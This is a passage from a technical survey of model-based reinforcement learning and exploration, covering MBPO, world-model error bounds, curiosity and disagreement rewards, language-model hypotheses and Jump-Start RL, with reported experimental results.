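The analysis by Janner and colleagues also shows why a model has to generalize. They first assumed the worst case, in which the model's error on new states could be as high as ε_m + 2ε_π. This is always more than ε_π, so the best rollout length was always zero. They then measured how fast the error of trained models grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, and found that it grew more slowly for models with more training data. The proof alone gives no reason to use a model, so the case for using one depends on this measurement.

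### MBPO

Janner and colleagues built model-based policy optimization (MBPO) on branched rollouts. It trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free method in which the actor also receives a bonus for keeping its actions varied.

1. Train an *ensemble* of seven networks on all the real transitions so far. Each predicts the next state and the reward, and how uncertain they are.
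2. Take one action in the real environment and store the result.
3. Pick 400 stored states at random and roll out the current policy for k steps from each. At every step, choose one of the networks at random to make the prediction.
4. Update the actor and critic 20 to 40 times on the imagined data, then return to step 2. At regular intervals, return to step 1 instead and retrain the networks.

The random choice in step 3 makes it harder for the policy to exploit the networks' mistakes. A strategy that relies on one network's mistake will probably fail at the next step, when another network makes the prediction.

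On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC after 3 million. Learning took the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time for a one-legged hopping robot and 40 minutes for a two-legged walker. When Janner and colleagues ran SAC with as many updates per step as MBPO but no imagined data, it learned only slightly faster than usual, so most of the gain came from the model.

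For the hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, although the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and rollouts of 500 steps were too long. Returns in the model closely tracked real returns, so the policy did not seem to be exploiting the model. Across all tasks, the model tended to underestimate real returns.

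### Errors in states and errors in rewards

A world model usually predicts rewards as well as states, and the two kinds of error do different damage. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derived a limit with a separate term for each. For an environment without randomness,

|real return − return in the model| ≤ ε_rew/(1 − γ) + ε_dyn γL_r(1 + L_π)/[(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

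Here ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest errors in the reward and the next state, over all states and actions. L_f, L_r and L_π are upper bounds on how much the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change when their inputs change by one unit.

An error in the reward affects the return only at the step where it occurs. An error in the state also changes everything that comes afterwards, so its effect on the return depends on how sensitive the environment is. With a discount factor of 0.9 and L_r and L_π both equal to 1, the reward error has a coefficient of 10, while the state error has a coefficient of about 64 if L_f is 0.4 and 180 if L_f is 0.5. The formula applies only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1, which roughly means that small deviations die out, so it does not cover cases such as a robot about to lose its balance.

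Timor and colleagues checked the limit on 525 small problems. It always held, but in the median case it was about 65 times the actual difference. In a few cases it almost exactly equaled the difference, so dividing the limit by 65 would make it too low for those problems.

The same formula gives a rule for dividing a budget between data about states and data about rewards. With worst-case sensitivities, the rule was wrong by a median factor of about 2,000 on one set of problems. It was typically within about 6% on other problems, where the researchers used measured sensitivities. However, measuring sensitivities requires evaluating the policy under many altered models, which may be impractical for a large system.

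In an experiment in an artificial environment, training the model on ten times as much data reduced its squared error in predicting the reward by about 89%, but its squared error in predicting the next state by only about 22%. The gap is partly because the state consists of many numbers and the reward is only one.

Timor and colleagues then asked how errors in the reward affect learning with REINFORCE, a simple method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. If the errors are independent and average zero, the average update is still correct. The errors only add variance to individual updates, and this added variance shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. It can therefore make sense to buy many cheap, noisy ratings to use as rewards. Paying twice as much per rating is worth it only if that cuts the variance of the noise by more than half.

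A systematic error does not average out. If one action is worth 1 and another 0, but the reward model adds 1.5 to the second, more rollouts only make the policy more certain to choose the wrong action. A bias does harm when it depends on what the policy does. In episodes of fixed length, adding 0.5 to every reward is harmless because it raises all returns equally and leaves their order unchanged.

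A learned reward model turns random noise in its training data into bias, as the world model does in the slippery-floor example. Averaging over many rollouts reduces the effect of noise when each rollout gets a fresh rating, for example from a person. It doesn't help when a fixed network rates them all, because the network repeats the same errors.

### Why MBPO failed on other robots

MBPO's good results came from six OpenAI Gym tasks. On seven of fifteen tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, it did no better than a random policy, according to the second of the two studies by Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (the first lists six). SAC, which is MBPO without the imagined data, learned these tasks.

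In their first study, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested several explanations.

- **Accumulating errors.** They used rollouts of one step, so errors had no chance to build up.
- **Poor settings.** They varied the size of the networks, the learning rate and the training schedule. The model became more accurate, but the policy did not improve.
- **Too much imagined data.** They varied the share of imagined data in each batch between 0 and 95%. On a task in which a humanoid robot has to stand up, even a small share did severe damage.
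- **An inaccurate model.** They replaced the model with the simulator itself, which makes no errors. MBPO could now learn tasks on which it had failed, but in four of six tasks it still did not consistently beat SAC.
- **Networks that had lost the ability to learn.** Long training on changing data can cause this. Restarting the actor and critic at intervals made MBPO much better on two tasks with a four-legged robot. But the same restarts helped SAC too, and on most tasks SAC stayed well ahead.

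They concluded that the gap was fundamental. Their second study found two simpler causes.

The first problem was scale. MBPO's networks predict a list of numbers that includes the reward, and a single training objective covers the whole list. Suppose the speed of a joint typically varies by 10 and the reward by 0.1. A 1% error in the speed then adds as much squared error as ignoring the reward completely. On the humanoid task, the predicted rewards were all close to zero, even where the recorded rewards were much higher. Since 95% of the training data was generated by the model, the critic learned to assign a low value to everything the robot did.

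The second cause was that the networks predicted the change in the state instead of the new state. This is common practice, because most parts of the state change little in one step. But on the humanoid task it made the predictions much more uncertain, so the imagined states were unreliable.

The fix was to rescale all the predicted quantities to a similar size and to predict the new state directly. Rescaling alone helped a little, and direct prediction alone hardly helped at all. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks and did as well as before on the Gym tasks.

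The other two tasks involve a hopping robot with touch sensors. The sensor readings jump when the foot lands, but MBPO's networks can predict only a bell curve around a single value. Without the touch readings, the repaired MBPO matched SAC on one of the two tasks. Model error may not be the only problem, because in the first study MBPO did worse than SAC on hopping tasks even with a perfect model.

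On the humanoid task the model made good behavior look worthless, whereas in VizDoom it had made bad behavior look good. Real experience corrects overestimates more easily than underestimates, because the agent goes to the states it overestimates. The predicted rewards for the humanoid were near zero even though Barkley and Fridovich-Keil had trained the networks on the experience of a successful SAC agent.

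### Filters based on disagreement

Many successors to MBPO try to recognize bad predictions and leave them out, usually by measuring how much the networks in the ensemble disagree. The networks extrapolate differently where there is little data, so disagreement is a sign that a prediction has little data behind it.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two of these methods on the humanoid task. M2AC generated ten imagined transitions at a time, kept the five with the least disagreement, and reduced their rewards in proportion to that disagreement. MACURA rejected every transition above a certain level of disagreement, so it could throw away a whole batch. Neither did better than a random policy. When the researchers repaired the networks without changing the filters, both methods learned the task.

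The filters probably failed because all seven networks had trained with the same badly scaled objective. The networks would then tend to agree on rewards that were too low, and a filter based on disagreement cannot detect an error that every network shares. M2AC's penalty may have made the problem worse, since it lowered the rewards further. This result comes from one task, and the researchers did not tune the filters extensively, so it does not show that filters are useless. They can still help against errors caused by a lack of data.

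The same limit applies to MBPO's random choice of network, which protects against one network's mistakes but not against a mistake that all of them make.

### Using the model only at the beginning

An agent can also stop using its model once the policy is good enough. In *Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-based Acceleration* (2016), Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues tried this with simulated robot arms. They first generated imagined rollouts with the simulator's own physics, and the arms learned much faster. When they used a neural network as the model instead, the advantage disappeared.

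The network may have needed more data to learn the physics than the policy needed to learn the task. A robot may only need to close its fingers at the right moment to grasp an object, but a model of the same action has to predict contact and friction.

Gu and colleagues then used a much simpler model, a separate linear formula for each time step, refitted every five episodes. The formulas needed to be accurate only near the arm's most recent movements. With imagined rollouts of 5 to 10 steps, the policy learned from a fifth to a half as much real data as before. But the method only works if the arm starts each episode in nearly the same position.

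On a task with a gripper, the imagined rollouts were switched off after 130 episodes, or 20,000 steps. Performance dipped briefly and then continued to improve. Switching them off also stopped the value estimates from diverging after reaching a good level, as they had often done on this task.

MBPO instead lengthens its rollouts as training goes on, probably because its networks become more accurate with more data, which allows longer rollouts under the rule γᵏ ε_π > ε′. A linear model cannot represent a sudden contact, however much data it has, so its bias stays about the same while the policy improves. Eventually the imagined data is worse than what the policy has already learned.

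### Fresh data and trust scores

If a model is wrong because the policy now reaches new situations, the obvious remedy is to collect data there. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their model only once, on random play, which was enough for a simple game. For harder tasks, they proposed repeatedly acting in the real environment, retraining the model and improving the policy. World-VLA-Loop follows this pattern for robots.

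*Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) measured how much fresh data helps by comparing MERL, the method it introduces, with versions that lack some of its parts. The tasks come from a robot simulator, which stands in for the real environment. At each stage of reinforcement learning, every version collected the same number of new attempts, and some versions also trained on imagined rollouts from a video model.

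| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.2% |
| Real attempts only | 77.2% |
| Real and imagined, fixed video model | 73.3% |
| The same, with trust scores | 75.1% |
| Real and imagined, video model updated with new attempts | 76.2% |
| The same, with trust scores (MERL) | 79.7% |

Imagined data from a fixed video model made the policy four percentage points worse. Updating the model recovered about three of those points, but the policy was still no better than one trained without imagined data. Only the combination of updates and trust scores beat the policy trained without imagined data, by 2.5 points. MERL's average varied by about 0.7 points across repeated runs, so this gain is probably real, but the one-point gap between the policy trained with updates alone and the one trained without imagined data may not be.

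After each update, MERL replays recorded actions in the video model and compares the result with what actually happened. When the error is larger, it uses a smaller share of imagined data in training and shorter rollouts. This is similar to the rule for k, except that MERL measures the error during training. A small network also estimates the error of each imagined segment. MERL is more likely to train on segments with lower estimated error, and it gives them more weight.

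The estimates are informative, since policies trained on the most trusted third of the segments learned faster than policies trained on an equal number from the least trusted third. The correlation between estimated and actual error was 0.68 for the second to fourth segments of a rollout and 0.64 for the third and fourth alone. The estimates therefore become less reliable later in a rollout, as errors accumulate.

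On a real robot, MERL succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, and the version without trust scores succeeded in 24. Forty attempts are too few to be sure of a difference of that size. All the methods in this test trained on a fixed set of demonstrations, so the test did not measure the value of fresh data.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, used a similar score to adjust the reward. They trained a network to look at a short piece of generated video, together with the robot's planned actions, and estimate how far the video departs from what would really happen. They call such departures hallucinations. If the estimate is H, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the video earned a reward R, the policy receives

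(1 − αH)R

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.3, an apparent success in a video with H = 0.5 counts for 0.85 instead of 1.

The table shows success rates on three groups of simulated tasks, with α = 0.3 throughout. The video model did not change during training.

| Tasks | Before practice | Practice without the score | Practice with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
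| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Average | 48.7% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

The average rose by 15 points. Practice in the video model accounted for 12.2 of those points and the score for only 2.8. On the Goal tasks, the score made the result slightly worse. Setting α = 1 raised success on those tasks to 66.2%, but Chen and colleagues could only learn this by testing the policies outside the video model. Ha and Schmidhuber had the same difficulty with the temperature.

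The score can't rely on picture quality alone, because a sharp video can still show something that would not happen. In a separate test, people marked 18 of 50 generated clips as hallucinated. When the network scored one of these clips against one that was not hallucinated, it gave the hallucinated clip the higher score 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality identified the hallucinated clip only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

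The penalty reduces the reward for successes that may not be real, but if the reward model wrongly gives a good attempt a reward of 0, the penalty leaves it at 0. It therefore could not have corrected the rewards that MBPO predicted for the humanoid robot.

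## Choosing experiments that teach a predictor

Ha and Schmidhuber's model of VizDoom was wrong about deliberate movements because it had trained only on random play. An agent can fill such gaps by choosing actions whose outcomes the model hasn't learned yet. Its policy then generates the world model's training data. Although this data is real, the model will still be badly trained if the policy keeps acting in the wrong places.

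### A reward for the model's errors

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes how the 1990 contest works. The controller receives a reward whenever the model's prediction differs from what happens, so it learns to bring about situations that the model predicts badly. As the model trains on these situations, its predictions improve, the reward shrinks, and the controller moves on to other situations. Schmidhuber called this curiosity and boredom. In the first version, the model network had an extra output that estimated its own error, and the controller learned to maximize that output.

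If the agent also has a task, the two rewards add up:

r = r_task + β r_curiosity

where β sets the weight of curiosity. Herrmann and colleagues argue that the extra term hardly distorts the task in the long run, because it vanishes once the model has learned everything.

However, some things are impossible to learn. Suppose an agent can watch either of two screens that each show black or white at every step. A coin flip decides the color on the first screen, so half of the model's predictions are wrong however long it trains. The second screen follows a hidden pattern, and five rounds of training reduce the model's error rate from 0.5 to 0.05.

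| Rounds of training on the screen | Error, coin | Error, pattern | Progress, coin | Progress, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is the error, both screens give the same reward at first. After one round on the pattern, the coin gives a reward of 0.50 and the pattern only 0.41, so the agent moves to the coin and stays there, and the model never learns the rest of the pattern. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows static.

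An agent can get stuck this way even without randomness. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot that pushes a bunch of keys. Physics determines where each key ends up, but the result is so hard to predict that the robot might play with the keys indefinitely.

### A reward for learning progress

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for decreases in the model's error instead of for the error itself. This reward, called *learning progress*, is shown in the last two columns of the table. The coin now gives no reward, while the pattern gives 0.09 per round until the model has learned it. After that, neither screen gives a reward, so the agent has no reason to stay at either.

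Schmidhuber's system had four networks. The world model made predictions, and a confidence network estimated how wrong they would be. A third network used Q-learning to estimate how much each action would improve that confidence, and the controller learned to choose the best action. In a test environment with 100 states, some reactions were random and others predictable. The model's error on the predictable ones fell up to ten times faster than when the agent moved at random. The test did not include an agent rewarded for error, as in 1990, so it does not show how much of the gain came from rewarding progress instead.

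Progress is harder to measure than error because it is a small difference between two uncertain error estimates. If the agent estimates the error rate on the coin screen from 25 predictions per round, the estimate typically changes by 0.14 between rounds, which is more than the real progress on the pattern. These changes cancel out over many rounds if a rise in error counts as a negative reward. Some methods instead reward the absolute size of the change, so that the agent also returns to things the model has forgotten. With these methods, the agent would keep receiving an average reward of about 0.11 per round from the coin forever.

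In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) get a steadier measurement from a second network, which learns to predict the error that the previous version of the world model would make on a given move. The reward is this expected error minus the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, the reward is zero only if the model has learned nothing. A positive reward gives only an upper limit on how much the model has learned.

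They tested the method in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 positions and a wall that flickered with random pixels. Their agent visited 1,434 positions on average, more than with any other reward they tried. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, it began to score well within 20 million steps, while a well-known earlier method needed 50 million.

### A reward for disagreement

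Another way to ignore noise is to compare the predictions of several models. Pathak and colleagues trained an ensemble of five networks, each from a different starting point and on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The agent's reward for an action is the variance of the networks' predictions. This encourages it to collect real data where the networks disagree, whereas MBPO's successors use disagreement to decide which imagined data to discard.

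On the coin screen, each network learns to predict the average outcome. If each estimated the probability of white by counting the white images in its sample, the estimates would typically differ by about 0.16 after 10 flips and 0.016 after 1,000. The disagreement shrinks, although every network still mispredicts half the flips.

Pathak and colleagues let agents explore a maze with a television whose channel they could change. Agents rewarded for disagreement learned to reach the goal faster than agents rewarded for prediction error. Without the television, the two groups did about equally well.

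Hou and colleagues later compared all three rewards on a simulated car in a valley. They measured how many of 100 combinations of position and speed the car reached. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
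| Prediction error | 91% | 13% |
| Disagreement | 91% | 61% |
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |

The prediction-error method in the table was already partly protected against noise because it ignored features of the observation that the agent could not influence. This does not help when the agent can switch the noise on. In the noisy version, the difference between disagreement and learning progress could be due to chance, since results for learning progress varied by about 15 points between runs. Without noise, the agent explored more when it used disagreement.

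Another advantage of disagreement is that the agent can calculate it before acting, whereas prediction error and learning progress both require the real outcome. Pathak and colleagues used this on a robot arm in front of a table of objects. The robot could calculate directly how to change an action to increase disagreement, without learning this by trial and error. After 700 interactions, it touched unfamiliar objects in 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random movements. A robot rewarded for prediction error did so in 1%, but it had to learn by trial and error, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. In simulation, the direct method learned about ten times faster than trial and error even when both used disagreement as the reward.

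### Plan2Explore

Most curious agents discover that a place is new only by visiting it, when it is no longer new. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) combines disagreement with an early version of Dreamer in an agent called Plan2Explore, which can look for new places in imagined trajectories before visiting them. The agent repeats three steps.

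1. Train the world model on all the real experience so far, and train five small networks to predict the code of the next image from the model's current state and an action.
2. Train an exploration policy on imagined rollouts, where the reward at each step is the variance of the five predictions.
3. Run this policy in the real environment and add what happens to the stored experience.

The agent receives no task during this phase. Afterwards, the researchers give it a reward function, which it applies to its stored experience to learn a reward predictor. It then trains a new policy for the task entirely in imagination.

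Sekar and colleagues justify the reward with a formula for *information gain*, which is how much an observation would tell the agent about the correct model:

information gain = total uncertainty − uncertainty due to noise

Suppose half the networks predict with probability 1 that the next image will be black, and the other half predict with probability 1 that it will be white. The total uncertainty is 1 bit and none of it is noise, so looking at the screen would provide 1 bit of information. After long training on the coin screen, all the networks assign equal probability to black and white. The total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but all of it is noise, so the information gain is zero. A reward for prediction error is high in both cases. Variance only approximates information gain, and the approximation assumes that the amount of noise is the same everywhere.

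The researchers tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, with camera images as the only input. The table shows average scores out of 1,000 after 3.5 million steps. The agents in the first three rows explored without a task and then trained for one in imagination.

| How the agent chose its experience | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 342 |
| By the world model's prediction error | 489 |
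| By disagreement (Plan2Explore) | 564 |
| By the task's own rewards (Dreamer) | 695 |

Plan2Explore reached about four fifths of Dreamer's score without knowing the task while it collected its data. Its advantage over prediction error is less clear. It scored higher on 12 of the 20 tasks, but half of the difference in average score comes from one task, swinging up a pendulum. Even random exploration did better than Plan2Explore on four tasks. None of the tasks contained a noisy screen, so they did not test the main weakness of prediction error.

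Planning several steps ahead clearly improved the agent's scores. Sekar and colleagues also tried an agent that sought disagreement only one step away from states it had already visited. It scored lower than the agent that planned further ahead on all eight tasks in the comparison, with 9 points against 784 on a task that requires a two-legged "cheetah" to run.

Plan2Explore's data also worked for learning to run forward, run backward and do a flip. The data Dreamer collected while learning to run forward was no better than random data for the other two tasks. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a robot explores in a similar way, but to collect data for its vision network.

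Errors in the world model do less harm here than in Dreamer or MBPO. If the exploration policy finds an imaginary place where the networks disagree, the agent tries to go there, and the data it collects in the attempt corrects the model. An error that all five networks share is more serious, because the agent has no reason to explore where they agree.

### Experiments with yes-or-no answers

A system that predicts camera images has to predict every detail, including many that do not matter. Schmidhuber's later work allowed more abstract questions. In a system from 1997, two competing modules proposed computations and bet on whether the results would be yes or no. The winner received 1 and the loser −1, so each module looked for questions the other would answer wrongly.

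Herrmann and colleagues developed this idea in their self-invented experiments, for which the controller outputs the weights of a small network. These weights define the whole experiment, including when it stops and what counts as a yes. If the model gives a yes the probability p before the experiment and q after training on the result, the controller's reward is the information gain, here measured in bits:

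q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

If the model predicts yes with 90% confidence, the answer is no, and training lowers its estimate to 30%, the reward is about 1.5 bits. If the estimate falls from 50% to 45%, the reward is only 0.007 bits. Coin flips therefore earn little reward, and the controller earns the most from experiments that prove a confident prediction wrong. A small penalty for each step favors short experiments.

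The researchers tested two simpler systems, each with part of this design. In the first, set in the field of forces, the agent received a reward of 100 for reaching a hidden goal and −0.1 for each step. Because this environment has no randomness, the controller's reward for surprise was the model's prediction error. Each experiment lasted up to 100 steps. The system began with 100 random experiments and then designed 1,000 of its own.

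Over 30 runs, the designed experiments reached the goal more often per step than random ones. Without the reward for surprise, the agent never reached the goal in most runs. The designed experiments lasted 23 steps on average and the random ones 50, but shorter random experiments did no better, so length does not explain the difference. Over time the designed experiments became longer, despite the penalty for each step, and the model predicted their outcomes more accurately. The controller was apparently running out of short experiments whose outcomes the model could not already predict well.

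This measure of efficiency counts only the steps in the recorded experiments, not the trial experiments the controller used for training. The controller ran those trials by returning the environment to earlier states, and it took 100 training steps after each recorded experiment. The controller could also calculate how a change in an action would alter the outcome, which is possible in this simulation but not usually in the real world.

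The second system ran pure thought experiments. Each was a recurrent network with three internal units and no inputs that ran until it halted itself and output yes or no. The controller saw the last 1,000 experiments with their results and rewards, and its reward was the average information gain over all stored experiments. After a short initial phase, this reward declined steadily over 30,000 experiments, and the experiments became slightly longer. Herrmann and colleagues point out that some decline is inevitable because each new experiment makes up a smaller share of the model's training data. The system had no outside task, so the test does not show whether what the model learned was useful for anything else.

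### Hypotheses from language models

The methods so far start with no information about what might be worth trying. A language model trained on text about many environments can suggest something plausible. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du et al., 2023) uses a language model to suggest goals, such as cutting down a tree, based on a description of the agent's situation. The agent receives a reward when a description of what it has done is similar enough to one of the suggestions. This directs exploration towards sensible behavior, but the agent receives no such reward for discovering anything the language model did not suggest.

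*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to propose rules about the environment instead of goals. One language model predicts what will happen next in a text game where, for example, watering a seed makes a plant grow. A second writes hypotheses about the game, which are added to the first model's input. A small reinforcement-learning agent collects the evidence, and can be rewarded either for finding events that the first model predicts badly with the current hypotheses or for improvements in the predictions.

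Before adopting a new set of hypotheses, the system calculates how probable the latest 150 observed events are under the old set and under the new one. It always accepts the new set if the events are more probable under it. If they are less probable, the system accepts the new set with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old, which keeps the search from getting stuck on the first reasonable explanation.

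To find out which evidence is most useful, Levy and colleagues replaced the curious agent with fixed strategies. Hypotheses improved predictions under every strategy. Random actions produced mostly walking, so the hypotheses predicted walking best and the growth of plants and animals worst. Collecting only the hardest events did not work well either. A mix of events that matched the test worked best, and a strategy that moved gradually from easy events to hard ones did about equally well.

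*Retrieval Augmented Learning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares tested and untested ideas in small StarCraft II battles. After a move, a language model proposes a better strategy, which the agent tests when a similar situation comes up. The language model records the strategy's benefits and drawbacks, and after enough trials it turns these records into advice for later games. The table compares this method with no learning and with ordinary reflection, in which the model comments on the last move and uses its comments immediately. Each figure is the share of 20 games won.

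| Battle | No learning | Untested reflection | Tested advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Stalkers against three Zealots | 35% | 0% | 95% |
| Raid with two Adepts | 35% | 40% | 70% |
| Raid with three Phoenixes | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| Four Stalkers against a mixed group | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Four Stalkers against five Roaches | 30% | 55% | 50% |

In the first battle, untested ideas clearly hurt performance. The last two rows show no clear difference between tested and untested ideas, given only 20 games each. The comparison also favors tested advice because it drew on 25 episodes of practice, while reflection considered only the last move. The events in the game are real, but a language model judges whether a strategy worked, and it can misread them.

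A hypothesis written as a program allows a stricter test. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) stores each hypothesis as Python code, together with the situations it applies to, the observations that support it and a procedure for checking it. If an observation contradicts a hypothesis, the agent has to revise or withdraw it before exploring further. This suits environments without randomness, which the system is designed for. On the slippery floor, the agent would have to revise or withdraw the rule that a move to the right always succeeds, which is a useful approximation but fails a fifth of the time.

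A failed revision can also show where to explore. *Schema* (2026), which likewise keeps its knowledge of an environment in a program, describes a system by Seo and colleagues that uses failed revisions this way. Suppose an agent's rule is that pushing opens doors, but one door stays shut when pushed. Changing the rule to say that pushing does not open doors would fit the new observation but contradict the earlier ones. The rule must therefore be missing some distinction between doors, which the agent can look for by trying more doors.

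### When prior knowledge helps

A language model's suggestions can greatly help or harm the search for the treasure chest in the grid. With 20 columns, an agent that moves at random needs about a million episodes to open the chest. If the suggestions make it move right 90% of the time, it needs about eight episodes. If they make it move right only 10% of the time, it needs 10²⁰, and if they never make it move right, it will never find the chest.

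An agent can limit this risk by ignoring the suggestions in half its episodes. It then needs about 16 episodes instead of eight if the suggestions are good, and about two million if they are bad, twice as many as it would need without suggestions.

Prior knowledge should help most when the environment resembles what the language model has read about. Li and colleagues use this argument to explain why reflection works in Minecraft, where objects such as wool and swords are familiar from everyday life, but can fail in StarCraft, where the right decision depends on the rules of the game. Testing the language model's suggestions can expose false ones, but it cannot reveal a useful strategy that the model never proposed. The curious agent in WorldLLM addresses this problem because it can earn rewards for badly predicted events whether or not any hypothesis mentions them.

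A language model's suggestions also have to be useful enough to justify the time and computation they take. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a language model looks for the formula behind an environment by setting values, observing the results and revising its hypothesis. This makes sense when each experiment takes a lot of time or resources. When experiments are quick and easy to run, a small network can run far more of them in the same time. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) therefore uses a small network, called a scout, to explore. The scout has no knowledge of language and works from a simple symbolic description of the environment, but it can act orders of magnitude more often than the language model.

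## Guide policies that steer a learner's exploration

A guide policy can take the learner most of the way to a goal, whereas a language model that suggests a goal leaves the learner to work out how to reach it.

### Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning

In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), a guide policy begins each episode and the learner finishes it. The guide can be a network trained to imitate demonstrations, or even a hand-written script, and it stays fixed throughout training.

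1. Run the guide alone and measure how many steps it needs on average to finish the task. Set h slightly below that number.
2. In each episode, let the guide act for the first h steps and the learner for the rest.
3. Train the learner on the results with an ordinary reinforcement learning method.
4. When the two together perform well enough, reduce h and return to step 2. Once h reaches 0, the learner acts alone.

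The learner therefore practices the end of the task first and then works backwards. Starting the learner as a copy of the guide can work poorly with the many methods that also need a critic, because copying the policy leaves the critic untrained. When Uchendu and colleagues tried this, the critic's poor estimates made the copied policy worse.

### A chain of twenty choices

Suppose a task consists of 20 two-way choices in a row. A wrong choice takes the agent off the path for good, and only the twentieth correct choice brings a reward. An agent that chooses at random needs about a million episodes to earn the reward once, as it did to open the treasure chest in the grid with 20 columns.

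A guide can help even if it always reaches the twentieth choice and then picks the wrong option. A learner that copied this guide would never earn anything, but if the guide makes only the first 19 choices, the learner just has to find the right option at the last one, which takes two tries on average. Next the guide makes 18 choices. The learner already knows what to do at the twentieth, so it needs about two tries to learn the nineteenth. Working backward this way, it learns the whole path in about 40 episodes.

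The paper's two theoretical results generalize these numbers. The first is that an agent can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of the task, if all its value estimates start at zero and it explores only through random actions. The second is that a jump-started learner needs a number that grows only polynomially, provided that the guide *covers* the important states. This means that there is a number C such that, for every state and every step,

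probability that the best policy is in the state ≤ C × probability that the guide is in the state

The learner's average shortfall from the best return after T episodes is then at most of the order of

C H^(7/3) (SA/T)^(1/3)

for a task with H steps, S states and A actions. If the task becomes twice as long and everything else stays the same, T must grow by a factor of 2⁷, or 128, to keep the shortfall the same. Going from 20 to 40 choices in the chain makes random exploration about a million times as expensive.

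Coverage depends on which states the guide reaches, not on how good its next action is. The guide in the example has C = 1, even though it always fails. If it picked the right option 90% of the time, it would reach the twentieth choice in 13.5% of episodes. C would be about 7.4, and the learner would need about 130 episodes. With a guide that chose at random, the learner would need about two million episodes, twice as many as with no guide.

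### A gap in the guide's coverage

Suppose the guide is reliable for the first nine choices but always gets the tenth wrong. A wrong choice leaves the path for good, so the guide never reaches the eleventh choice or any later one. No finite C satisfies the condition, so the theorem gives no guarantee in this case.

The learner can still make progress from the tenth choice, but it has to guess 11 choices in a row correctly before it gets a reward. That takes 2¹¹, or 2,048, episodes on average, and learning the first nine choices then takes 18 more. The table gives the total for other gaps, ignoring any episodes wasted while h is still too large.

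| Guide's first wrong choice | Choices the learner must guess in a row | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 20th | 1 | 40 |
| 19th | 2 | 40 |
| 15th | 6 | 92 |
| 10th | 11 | 2,066 |
| 5th | 16 | 65,544 |
| 1st | 20 | 1,048,576 |

These totals also hold only if h keeps shrinking even when the learner has had no success. If the learner had to earn a reward before each reduction in h, it would never get past the first stage.

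A missing state does much less harm in tasks where the guide can return to the path. If the guide skipped only the eleventh choice, the learner would have to guess two choices in a row. This takes four episodes on average, the same as learning the two choices separately. Uchendu and colleagues conjecture that their method still works when coverage is partial, but their proof does not cover that case.

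### Results with simulated robots

In one set of experiments, a four-legged robot had to walk through a maze. The researchers trained a guide on recorded movements and then gave the learner a million steps of its own. They compared this with continuing to train the guide's networks. They also tried a version that picked h at random in each episode instead of gradually reducing it. The table shows normalized scores, averaged over 20 runs.

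| Maze | Recorded steps | Further training of the guide | Jump start, shrinking h | Jump start, random h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 10,000 | 0.1 | 16.7 | 3.8 |
| Medium | 100,000 | 32.8 | 86.7 | 56.2 |
| Medium | 1,000,000 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 87.8 |
| Large | 100,000 | 2.6 | 36.3 | 17.7 |
| Large | 1,000,000 | 62.4 | 62.9 | 48.6 |

The jump start helped most when there was enough data to train a mediocre guide but not a good one. With only 1,000 recorded steps, every method scored zero in these mazes, probably because the guide never got near the goal. With a million, the jump start made almost no difference. It could also do worse than training the guide further. On a task in which a robot hand opens a door, the jump start scored 28.5 with the full set of recordings, compared with 50.2 for further training.

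In another experiment, a robot arm learned to pick up a particular object using camera images. A guide that had imitated 2,000 demonstrations succeeded in 8.4% of attempts. The learner reached 52% with this guide. The same learning method reached 15% without a guide, even with the demonstrations in its replay buffer. A guide trained to pick up any object was almost as useful, even though it picked up the right one only 5% of the time. On these grasping tasks, choosing h at random eventually worked about as well as shrinking it, so reaching good states seems to have mattered more than the order in which the learner practiced from them.

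A bad guide can make learning slower than random exploration would. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of a guide that stands still in a maze. It uses up the first h steps of every episode, so the learner makes little progress until h shrinks.

### Partial solutions as guides for language models

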